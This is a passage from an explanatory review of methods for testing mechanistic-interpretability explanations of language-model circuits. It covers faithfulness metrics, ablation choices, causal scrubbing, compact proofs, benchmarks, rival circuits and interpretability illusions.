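The third account comes from the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which parallel paths compute a sum's approximate size and its last digit. One feature on the last-digit path acts like an entry in a table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, if the other path narrows the answer to between 90 and 99, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

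Much of the disagreement between the three accounts is about the level of description. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activation is also a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 depends on the result's approximate size, which a helix can supply through its line and the circle with the longest period. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so they may partly have described the same neurons in different terms. The two paths in Haiku resemble the long and short periods of the helix, but this does not show that Haiku has a helix, because the models and methods were different.

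Researchers still disagree about how the parts work together. In the helix account, some layers build a representation of $a + b$ and later layers use it, so changing that representation should change what the later neurons do. The heuristics account doesn't require this order, because many independent rules add to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for two stages in GPT-J favours the helix account for sums below 200. Nikankin and colleagues covered a wider range of arithmetic and argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Both accounts could be right if a model combines methods or changes method between sums. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* addresses this possibility by joining several candidate algorithms into one abstraction.

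None of the three accounts matches the method taught in schools, where a person adds the units, carries the one and then adds the tens. Claude described this method when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done such a sum. The method is a correct algorithm for addition, but the attribution graph shows no sign that the model used it. The model could have learned the explanation from human writing about arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

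## How is an explanation tested for faithfulness?

An explanation of a circuit usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own test. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They also gave each head a role, such as copying a name, and said that together the heads carry out a procedure that eliminates the repeated name. Researchers can test the list of heads by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour survives. To test a role, they have to swap the head's activations in ways that shouldn't change the behaviour if the role is right. Even if an explanation passes both tests, its description of the overall procedure can still be wrong.

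### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their list of heads by three criteria that researchers still use. Let $F(X)$ be the right answer's average lead when the components in $X$ work normally and the researcher ablates all the others. For a whole model $M$ and a circuit $C$:

- The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so that it behaves like the whole model.
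- It is complete if $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same components.
- It is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large for some subset $K$ of the other components.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work, because the formula compares only outputs. A circuit could match the model's outputs while computing them differently.

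In an invented model, a main head supplies 3 logits of the lead and a minor head supplies 1. A backup head supplies nothing while the main head works and 3 logits when it doesn't. The table shows the lead for the whole model and for two possible circuits:

| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit without the backup | Circuit with the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Main | 4 | 1 | 4 |
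| Main and backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful. The circuit without the backup is incomplete, because removing the main head lowers its lead to 1 while the model's lead stays at 4. In the larger circuit, the backup passes the minimality test because removing it after the main head lowers the lead from 4 to 1, although removing the backup alone would change nothing.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for ones that show the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed when they searched.

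*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. One of them, which completes the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. But the paper reports that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

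A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that existing circuits often reproduced their models' wrong answers less well than their right ones. Tracing computations the circuits had left out recovered some of the errors. Measuring the right answer's average lead over the wrong one can hide this problem, because a circuit that gets a sum right where the model gets it wrong would still score well.

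### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers often report faithfulness as a percentage, the circuit's lead for the correct answer divided by the whole model's. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with small changes to the method. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised it substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The version that best matched the original claim, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

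The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues had used the first calculation and that the second gave substantially higher scores. The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

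Different kinds of ablation give different scores because they remove different information. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is the same across the comparison prompts, so if the answer to each of those prompts is a name, the circuit only has to determine which name is correct. Zero ablation removes that shared information too, so the circuit also has to determine that the answer is a name.

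Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them and makes the connection essential. Conmy and colleagues had graded discovery algorithms that use resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues corrected the key and made all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

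Later work has not settled on one kind of ablation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses zero ablation by default. It reports that circuits found with patched activations typically fail to reproduce the behaviour when everything outside them is set to zero, because the patched values had kept much of the original information. However, zero ablation can make a good circuit look bad, since a component's activation may never be zero in practice.

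A faithfulness score can also be too high. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences that can lead readers to the wrong grammatical interpretation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one circuit of features scored 3.48, meaning its preference was about three and a half times as strong as the model's. The paper takes this as a sign that the circuit lacked many of the features that push the other way.

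### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

With so many ways to calculate a score, results from different papers are hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides common tasks and measures. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour, for example by the lead in logits, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. If the leads are 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and −1 for the empty circuit, the score is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Subtracting the empty circuit's result shows how much of the behaviour the chosen components restore.

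*MIB* requires a discovery method to produce circuits of several sizes and plots their faithfulness against size. One measure is the area under this curve, which is larger for methods that find the components most helpful to the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for methods whose circuits match the model, including any components that make the model worse at the task. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 scores higher on the first measure than a perfect match, which has a faithfulness of 1, but counts as an error of 0.2 on the second.

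In another part of the benchmark, methods have to find where a model stores a given variable, such as a digit to carry in a sum, and interchange interventions test whether they succeeded. This checks whether part of the model plays a particular role, but somebody has to propose that role first. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods did substantially better than earlier ones at finding variables. However, Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, so a better result may not mean that a method has found a variable the model uses. In the circuit-finding part of the task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved results.

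Neither part asks for a description in words. A method could lead the rankings with a list of connections that nobody has labelled.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) that checks claims about what components do, as well as which components are involved. A component's supposed role implies which of its activations are interchangeable. If a head records only whether a name occurs twice, its activation from one prompt with a repeated name should work equally well in any other such prompt. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and measures how much worse the model performs.

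Suppose a network reads three numbers and always answers correctly whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes a hypothesis with two nodes: component A records whether the first number is greater than 3, component B records the same about the second, and nothing else matters. For the input (5, 2, 7), the test goes like this:

1. For A, draw a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
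2. For B, draw a random input whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (1, 3, 9).
3. Replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. This includes the second and third numbers where they feed into A, the first and third where they feed into B, and the output of every other component.
4. Run the rest of the network on these values and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 2, 7), which is "yes".

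Repeating this for many inputs gives an average loss. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers every question correctly.

Suppose another researcher claims that only A matters. B's activation then comes from a random input. If high and low numbers are equally common in both places, the network is still right whenever the first number is high, but when it is low, the answer depends on the random value of B and is wrong half the time. The overall error rate rises from zero to 25 per cent. Redwood Research normalises the result so that the original model's loss counts as 100 per cent and its loss on randomly shuffled labels counts as zero. Shuffling the labels gives an error rate of 37.5 per cent, so the hypothesis recovers (37.5 − 25)/37.5, or 33 per cent, of the performance.

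To test an explanation, Redwood Research replaces the model's activations with activations from other inputs, because the explanation is a claim about what information the model uses. Setting a component to zero tests a different claim, that the model could do without the component.

Some well-known explanations did badly on this test. The usual account of induction in a two-layer model is that a previous-token head prepares the keys for an induction head. This account recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance on text where induction often helps. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens, allowed more information from the first layer into its queries and values, and treated three first-layer heads as special cases. On a transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, an account of some of the heads recovered 88 per cent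 and an account of another head recovered 84 per cent, but the two combined recovered only 72 per cent. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, which gives them more chances to fail.

The number of replacements is also the test's main drawback. The algorithm follows every path from output to input separately, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. One run for the combined account of the brackets used up to 51 different inputs. The test also needs inputs that agree exactly on the proposed property, and the dataset may contain none if a head represents a continuous quantity or depends on a rare combination of names.

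A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If every first number above 3 in the dataset were even and every other first number were odd, the test couldn't distinguish a detector of large numbers from a detector of even ones. The test can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores components which suppress the right answer, because scrubbing them out may improve the model's performance. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this hurts performance most, an idea related to the adversarial ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues later built into training. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing in the same theory as interchange interventions, which also test whether the output changes as it should.

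Middling scores are hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *Causal Scrubbing*, wrote a few months later that nobody knew whether results like 20 or 50 per cent came from explanations that were basically wrong or from ones that were mostly right but missed minor factors. In a later review of the work, he wrote that its negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He now doubts that faithful explanations of realistic models are feasible and would judge techniques by their usefulness on practical tasks. In a reply, another researcher reported that the account of modular addition had held up quite well under a version of the test, so the method doesn't reject every explanation.

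### Guarantees from compact proofs

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis on samples. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps prove that the model will perform well. The paper studies one-layer transformers without MLP layers that had learned to output the largest of several numbers.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact figure but soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. There are about 17 million sequences of four numbers from 1 to 64, and more than $10^{18}$ sequences of ten. A researcher who understands the model can instead write a verifier, a program that uses the explanation to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights.

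Suppose the explanation is that a head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In an invented model, copying the largest number gives it a lead of at least 10 logits, and the other numbers could reduce the lead by at most 20 if they got all the attention. If the largest number always gets at least a share $p$ of the attention, then

$$\text{lead} \ge 10p - 20(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.9$, the lead is at least 7 logits, so the verifier can guarantee the right answer without running the model. With $p = 0.6$, the lower bound drops to −2 logits, so the verifier can't guarantee the right answer even if the model gives it.

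*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes proving a bound from an explanation as a test of the explanation's accuracy and simplicity, because an accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simple one allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs based on different amounts of understanding of the model and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter. They also found that the tightness of the bound could be used to measure how faithful the explanation is.

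The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves small remainders in the weights that follow no known pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all combine to do the most harm. As the remainders accumulate, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. A loose bound can therefore come from this worst-case assumption as well as from a mistaken explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for typical cases might avoid the problem. They could not shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit by much, and they left larger models and models with MLP layers to future work.

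### Scoring a description in words

The tests so far need a precise hypothesis, but most people would read an explanation written in sentences. Explainer-simulator scores, like those Arora and colleagues used, measure how well a label predicts activations. Researchers can also compare the sentences with a correct answer, but only for models whose circuits are already understood.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 84 small transformers for tasks such as counting and sorting. Each began as a written program, and earlier researchers trained it to follow the program's structure with more natural weights. Khan and colleagues could therefore look up what each of the 163 components does. They gave a language model agent the circuit and some examples. The agent observed each component,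 proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervention, starting again if the test refuted it. It then chose one of five general roles for each component and described what the component and the whole circuit do.

Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a sample of 17 components, their grades agreed substantially with those of human judges.

| Agent's model | Correct general role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task |
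|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Choosing a component's general role is much easier than describing that role accurately. Always choosing the most common role would be right for 44 per cent of the components. Qwen chose correctly for two thirds, but its descriptions were poor. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started with hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often failed later because their tests were incomplete, their code had errors or they never resolved their hypotheses.

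The agent also explained most of a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. With Claude, it described eight components correctly, and with GPT-5.4, it described six correctly and three partly. For a natural model like this one, the only reference answer is an earlier human analysis, which may be incomplete and which the agent may have seen in training. Khan and colleagues left the name task out of their benchmark for that reason.

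*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, February 2026) presents a pipeline that writes explanations of a model's predictions on the name task. The study, part of a master's thesis, tested GPT-2 small on 50 prompts made from 25 pairs of names and two templates. Mahale used activation patching to identify six heads and took their roles from Wang and colleagues. A template or a language model then wrote a sentence or two explaining the prediction for each prompt. One explanation was that the model predicts "Mary" because L9H9 gives that name 66.5 per cent of its attention and "John" only 7 per cent.

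Mahale scored the explanations with two measures:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{h} \text{contribution}_h}{\text{lead}_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = 1 - \frac{\text{lead}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{lead}_{\text{original}}}$$

The sum covers the heads the explanation cites, and the ablated lead is the lead that remains without them. Sufficiency was 100 per cent and comprehensiveness was 22 per cent. Mahale concludes that the six heads are sufficient but not necessary, because backup heads take over when those six are missing. That fits what Wang and colleagues found when they ablated the name movers.

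The perfect sufficiency score is less impressive than it looks, because it is the sum of the heads' separate effects, not the result of running the six heads without the others. Mahale also reports that the heads account for only 61.4 per cent of the logit difference and doesn't reconcile the two figures. That percentage refers to the 6.89-logit gap between the original and altered prompts, so it equals 4.2 logits. This is more than the original lead of 3.36 logits, so a cap at 100 per cent could explain the perfect score, but the paper doesn't mention one.

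The comparison with random heads is more damaging. Six random heads had a sufficiency of 46.7 per cent and a comprehensiveness of 28.8 per cent. The harmonic mean of the two measures was 35.6 per cent for the random heads and 36.0 per cent for the heads in the explanation, so the explanation scored barely better than a random list.

These measures also depend only on which heads the text cites, so a sentence claiming that L9H9 suppresses "Mary" would score the same as one claiming that it copies "Mary". Mahale graded the wording separately and gave the language model's sentences 99 per cent and the template's 60 per cent. But the five criteria covered only whether a sentence named specific heads, gave attention percentages, and mentioned the prediction, the indirect object and the subject, not whether the mechanism it described was true.

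### Can people predict the model's behaviour?

An explanation that people understand should help them predict what the model will do, a property known as simulatability. No published study appears to have asked people to predict a language model's behaviour from an explanation of one of its circuits. Mahale lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Khan and colleagues had people grade descriptions against a known answer, and Arora and colleagues had an annotator write descriptions for a language model to use, but neither study tested whether people could use the descriptions to predict behaviour.

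Researchers have run such experiments with other kinds of explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 participants saw five images with an image classifier's decisions, some with maps of the regions that had mattered, and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. People predicted worse with uninformative maps than with no maps. If this also holds for circuits, a readable but false description could do more harm than an unlabelled diagram. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people and language models before and after they see a model's own account of its answer. Such an account may describe a different method from the one the model used, as Claude's did for addition.

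Experiments with people are hard to run at scale, so many researchers use a second model instead of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the original model's outputs and measures how much its accuracy improves when it also receives explanations. If it correctly predicts 72 per cent of the outputs without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the explanations score 8 percentage points. The paper relies on earlier evidence that such scores correlate with how useful people find an explanation.

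But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanation. A simulator predicting GPT-2 small's answer about Mary and John can simply work out the right name. Questions about the model's failures would be harder to answer that way. For example, knowing only the right answer gives no reason to expect GPT-2 small to make more mistakes when the prompt repeats the right name.

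## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers who test an explanation of a circuit rarely check whether a rival explanation would also pass. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria for a given behaviour. A rival matters only if it is incompatible, meaning it explains the same behaviour at the same level of detail but with a different algorithm, or with the same algorithm in a different part of the network.

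### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or by checking whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. Both procedures give the correct output for every input, so only the network's internal states could show which one it uses.

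Méloux and colleagues first ran every subnetwork alone, with everything else removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to assign each neuron in these circuits a logic gate that fitted its activations. More than one gate may fit, as in this invented example:

| Inputs | Activation | Read with a cut at 0.3 | Read with a cut at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
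| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

A reading counted as valid only if the gates of all the neurons fitted together from input to output. Even so, the network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid readings each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results. They tested each group with interchange interventions and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on arbitrarily flexible mappings, but these only sorted the activations of a few neurons into zeros and ones.

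None of the criteria yielded a unique explanation. Many circuits produced the right output, and many interpretations fit the activations of a single circuit. Perfect interchange accuracy did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one valid reading of a circuit. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, so some of the ambiguity probably comes from spare capacity.

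Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. These results show that the criteria can fail badly, but not how often they fail for transformers trained on text.

### Searching a language model for rival circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* took up that question in 2026, mainly with GPT-2 small. The researchers looked for circuits that work alone, with every other connection set to zero. Their search gives each connection $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$ and uses gradient descent to find a small set of connections that performs the task. Having found one circuit $R$, they searched again with an added penalty:

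$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty grows when the new search favours connections already in $R$, so the search looks for other ways to do the task.

On Wang and colleagues' name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both preferred the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those that appeared in at least one of the two circuits. On the other tasks, which covered grammar and the documentation of Python functions, the overlap ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent and accuracy from 91.3 to 100 per cent.

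The researchers also ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the penalty. The table shows the results for the name task:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between a pair of circuits | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Connections common to all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Average connections per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the low overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes as the first pair would share about 46 connections, an overlap of roughly 2 per cent, and the actual overlap is about twice that. Without the penalty, the overlap is about nine times the chance level. The paper warns that researchers could mistake this higher overlap for evidence of a single mechanism. But it may also mean that the model relies on some connections more than others, and that the penalty steers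 the search away from them.

The circuits also differ less in their components than in their connections. The first pair had 64.2 per cent of their components in common, though about 54 per cent would be expected by chance, because each circuit uses about 70 per cent of all the components.

Other discovery methods gave unstable results too. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads within a layer. A faster method that estimates effects from gradients returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. Some of this instability may be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a connection's effect varies greatly from input to input and that gradient estimates add further error. It points out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove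 it, because more data or better estimates might reduce the variation. The circuits found with the penalty are stronger evidence of non-identifiability, because each performs well when tested directly.

### How demanding were the tests?

A circuit passed the name test if it gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", even if the size of that lead or its predictions for other words differed from the model's. The researchers also ran another method, Edge Pruning, repeatedly with two objectives. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that the stricter objective keeps connections that have little to do with the task. That objective may also exclude circuits that reach the right name in a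 different way from the model.

The smallest circuit in the study makes this second possibility more plausible. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. On its own, the circuit predicted the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts. Yet in the full model L10H7 lowers the right name's logit, which McDougall and colleagues explained as copy suppression. The small circuit has no connection to the head's queries or keys, so the head presumably attends about equally to every token and suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, which would favour "Mary", the right answer.

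When the researchers excluded these three connections from the search, they could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well. They could still find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately, and concluded that no connection is essential. But if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by ranking the first name higher, without detecting any repetition.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits. It assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the output. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. For example, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 connections out of 100. If the output consists of 13 numbers, each with 10 distinguishable values, there are only $10^{13}$ distinguishable outputs, so at least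 two circuits must share one. With 14 numbers, there are $10^{14}$ distinguishable outputs, which is more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed. Each further test prompt adds more numbers, so guaranteeing a match across many prompts requires vastly more possible circuits. The proof also assumes that both circuits stay close to the full model.

The paper concludes that circuit discovery still finds meaningful mechanisms, but researchers should treat each circuit as one of many valid realisations, not as the only mechanism for a task.

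### When an intervention opens a new path

The rival circuits come from removing parts of a model. Replacing a value inside the model can also mislead, because the new value may push the model into a state it never normally enters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

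Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit passes $x$ to the output. The first unit also varies with the input, but its weight of 0 means it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

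Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the state for an input of 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction appears to be where the network stores $x$, although the patch did not change the third unit. The patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

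Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They searched both the MLP layer after the last S-inhibition heads and the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP layer contributed little. Makelov and colleagues then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed on average. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name moved ahead.

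| Patched part | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name movers' queries cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
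| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction clearly affected the lead, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. The residual stream direction passed both checks and closely resembled the direction that most affects where the name movers attend. DAS can therefore find either a faithful or a misleading direction, and a successful patch alone doesn't show which it has found.

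### The reply and a later test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check for disconnected parts also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output, and $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't. Patching only the first part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly classify the third unit as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that it is a mistake to call this an illusion.

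Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Only 4.2 per cent of answers changed, which they take as a sign that the search failed, since GPT-2 gets over 90 per cent of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that removes nearly half the lead matters even if it seldom changes the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may have produced a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer.

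The toy example does weaken the check for disconnected parts. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would swap the roles of the faithful and misleading directions. But the objection doesn't explain why one direction in GPT-2's MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer. If the layer normally carried the position signal, replacing all of it should have shifted the answer the same way.

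Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the comparison with the whole state into a general test. They proved that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer would have an effect of about −55 per cent, because the part's effect is 46.7 per cent and the whole layer's is about −8 per cent.

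They attribute much of the excess to how DAS is trained. Its usual objective rewards pushing harder towards the new answer, even past the change that the new input itself would cause. On film reviews, a direction that DAS learned in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When only the objective was changed, so that training aimed to match the effect of the real input, the learned effects came close to that target at the last state before the output across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not in itself better evidence for a direction, but it does not prove the direction false either, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

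### Redundancy, weak criteria or good enough?

A model may have several mechanisms for the same task, which could explain some of these findings. Backup heads show that models contain some redundancy, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to perform more tasks. But thousands of incompatible readings of six hidden neurons can't all describe separate mechanisms.

When the researchers removed the first of the rival circuits in GPT-2 and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though nearly 1,200 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The circuits are therefore not simply spare copies. Either the few connections they share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. The result shows that each circuit is enough by itself, but not that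 the model normally runs both.

The evidence better supports the view that current criteria are too weak. The three-connection circuit passed an accuracy test even though it included a head that normally opposes the right answer, and requiring circuits to match all the output probabilities made them more alike. But a stricter test does not guarantee a unique explanation. In the tiny networks, many candidates had perfect interchange accuracy. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single one out either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

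Others accept that an explanation need not be unique if people can use it to predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues read part of Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS this way. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Two circuits that agree on a set of test prompts have not been shown to make identical predictions, because they may disagree on other prompts. The Clock and the Pizza, for instance, give the same answers to many sums but with different levels of confidence.

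Researchers can control a model's answer without a correct explanation of how the model produces it. For example, they can change a fact that a model recalls by editing the weights of one MLP layer, even if the fact does not seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that such edits are nearly equivalent to patching a direction that activates a dormant path. They also cite evidence that editing one fact often fails to update related facts. So an explanation that lets researchers change one answer may not let them predict what else will change.

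### Testing explanations in other settings

If two explanations agree on the original prompts, researchers can look for prompts on which they disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper about machine learning in science, describes a formal version of this idea from causal inference. Invariant causal prediction looks for a set of variables $X_S$ whose relation to an outcome $Y$ is the same in every environment $e$:

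$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

The method depends on the contrast between environments, so more data from a single environment would not help. In the name task, the two orders of the names can serve as environments. A circuit that picks the first name is always right in one order and always wrong in the other, while a circuit that detects the repeated name works in both. Adding a sentence about Mary would also test a circuit that only suppresses the more frequent name, because both names would then occur twice. The full model usually still gets such prompts right.

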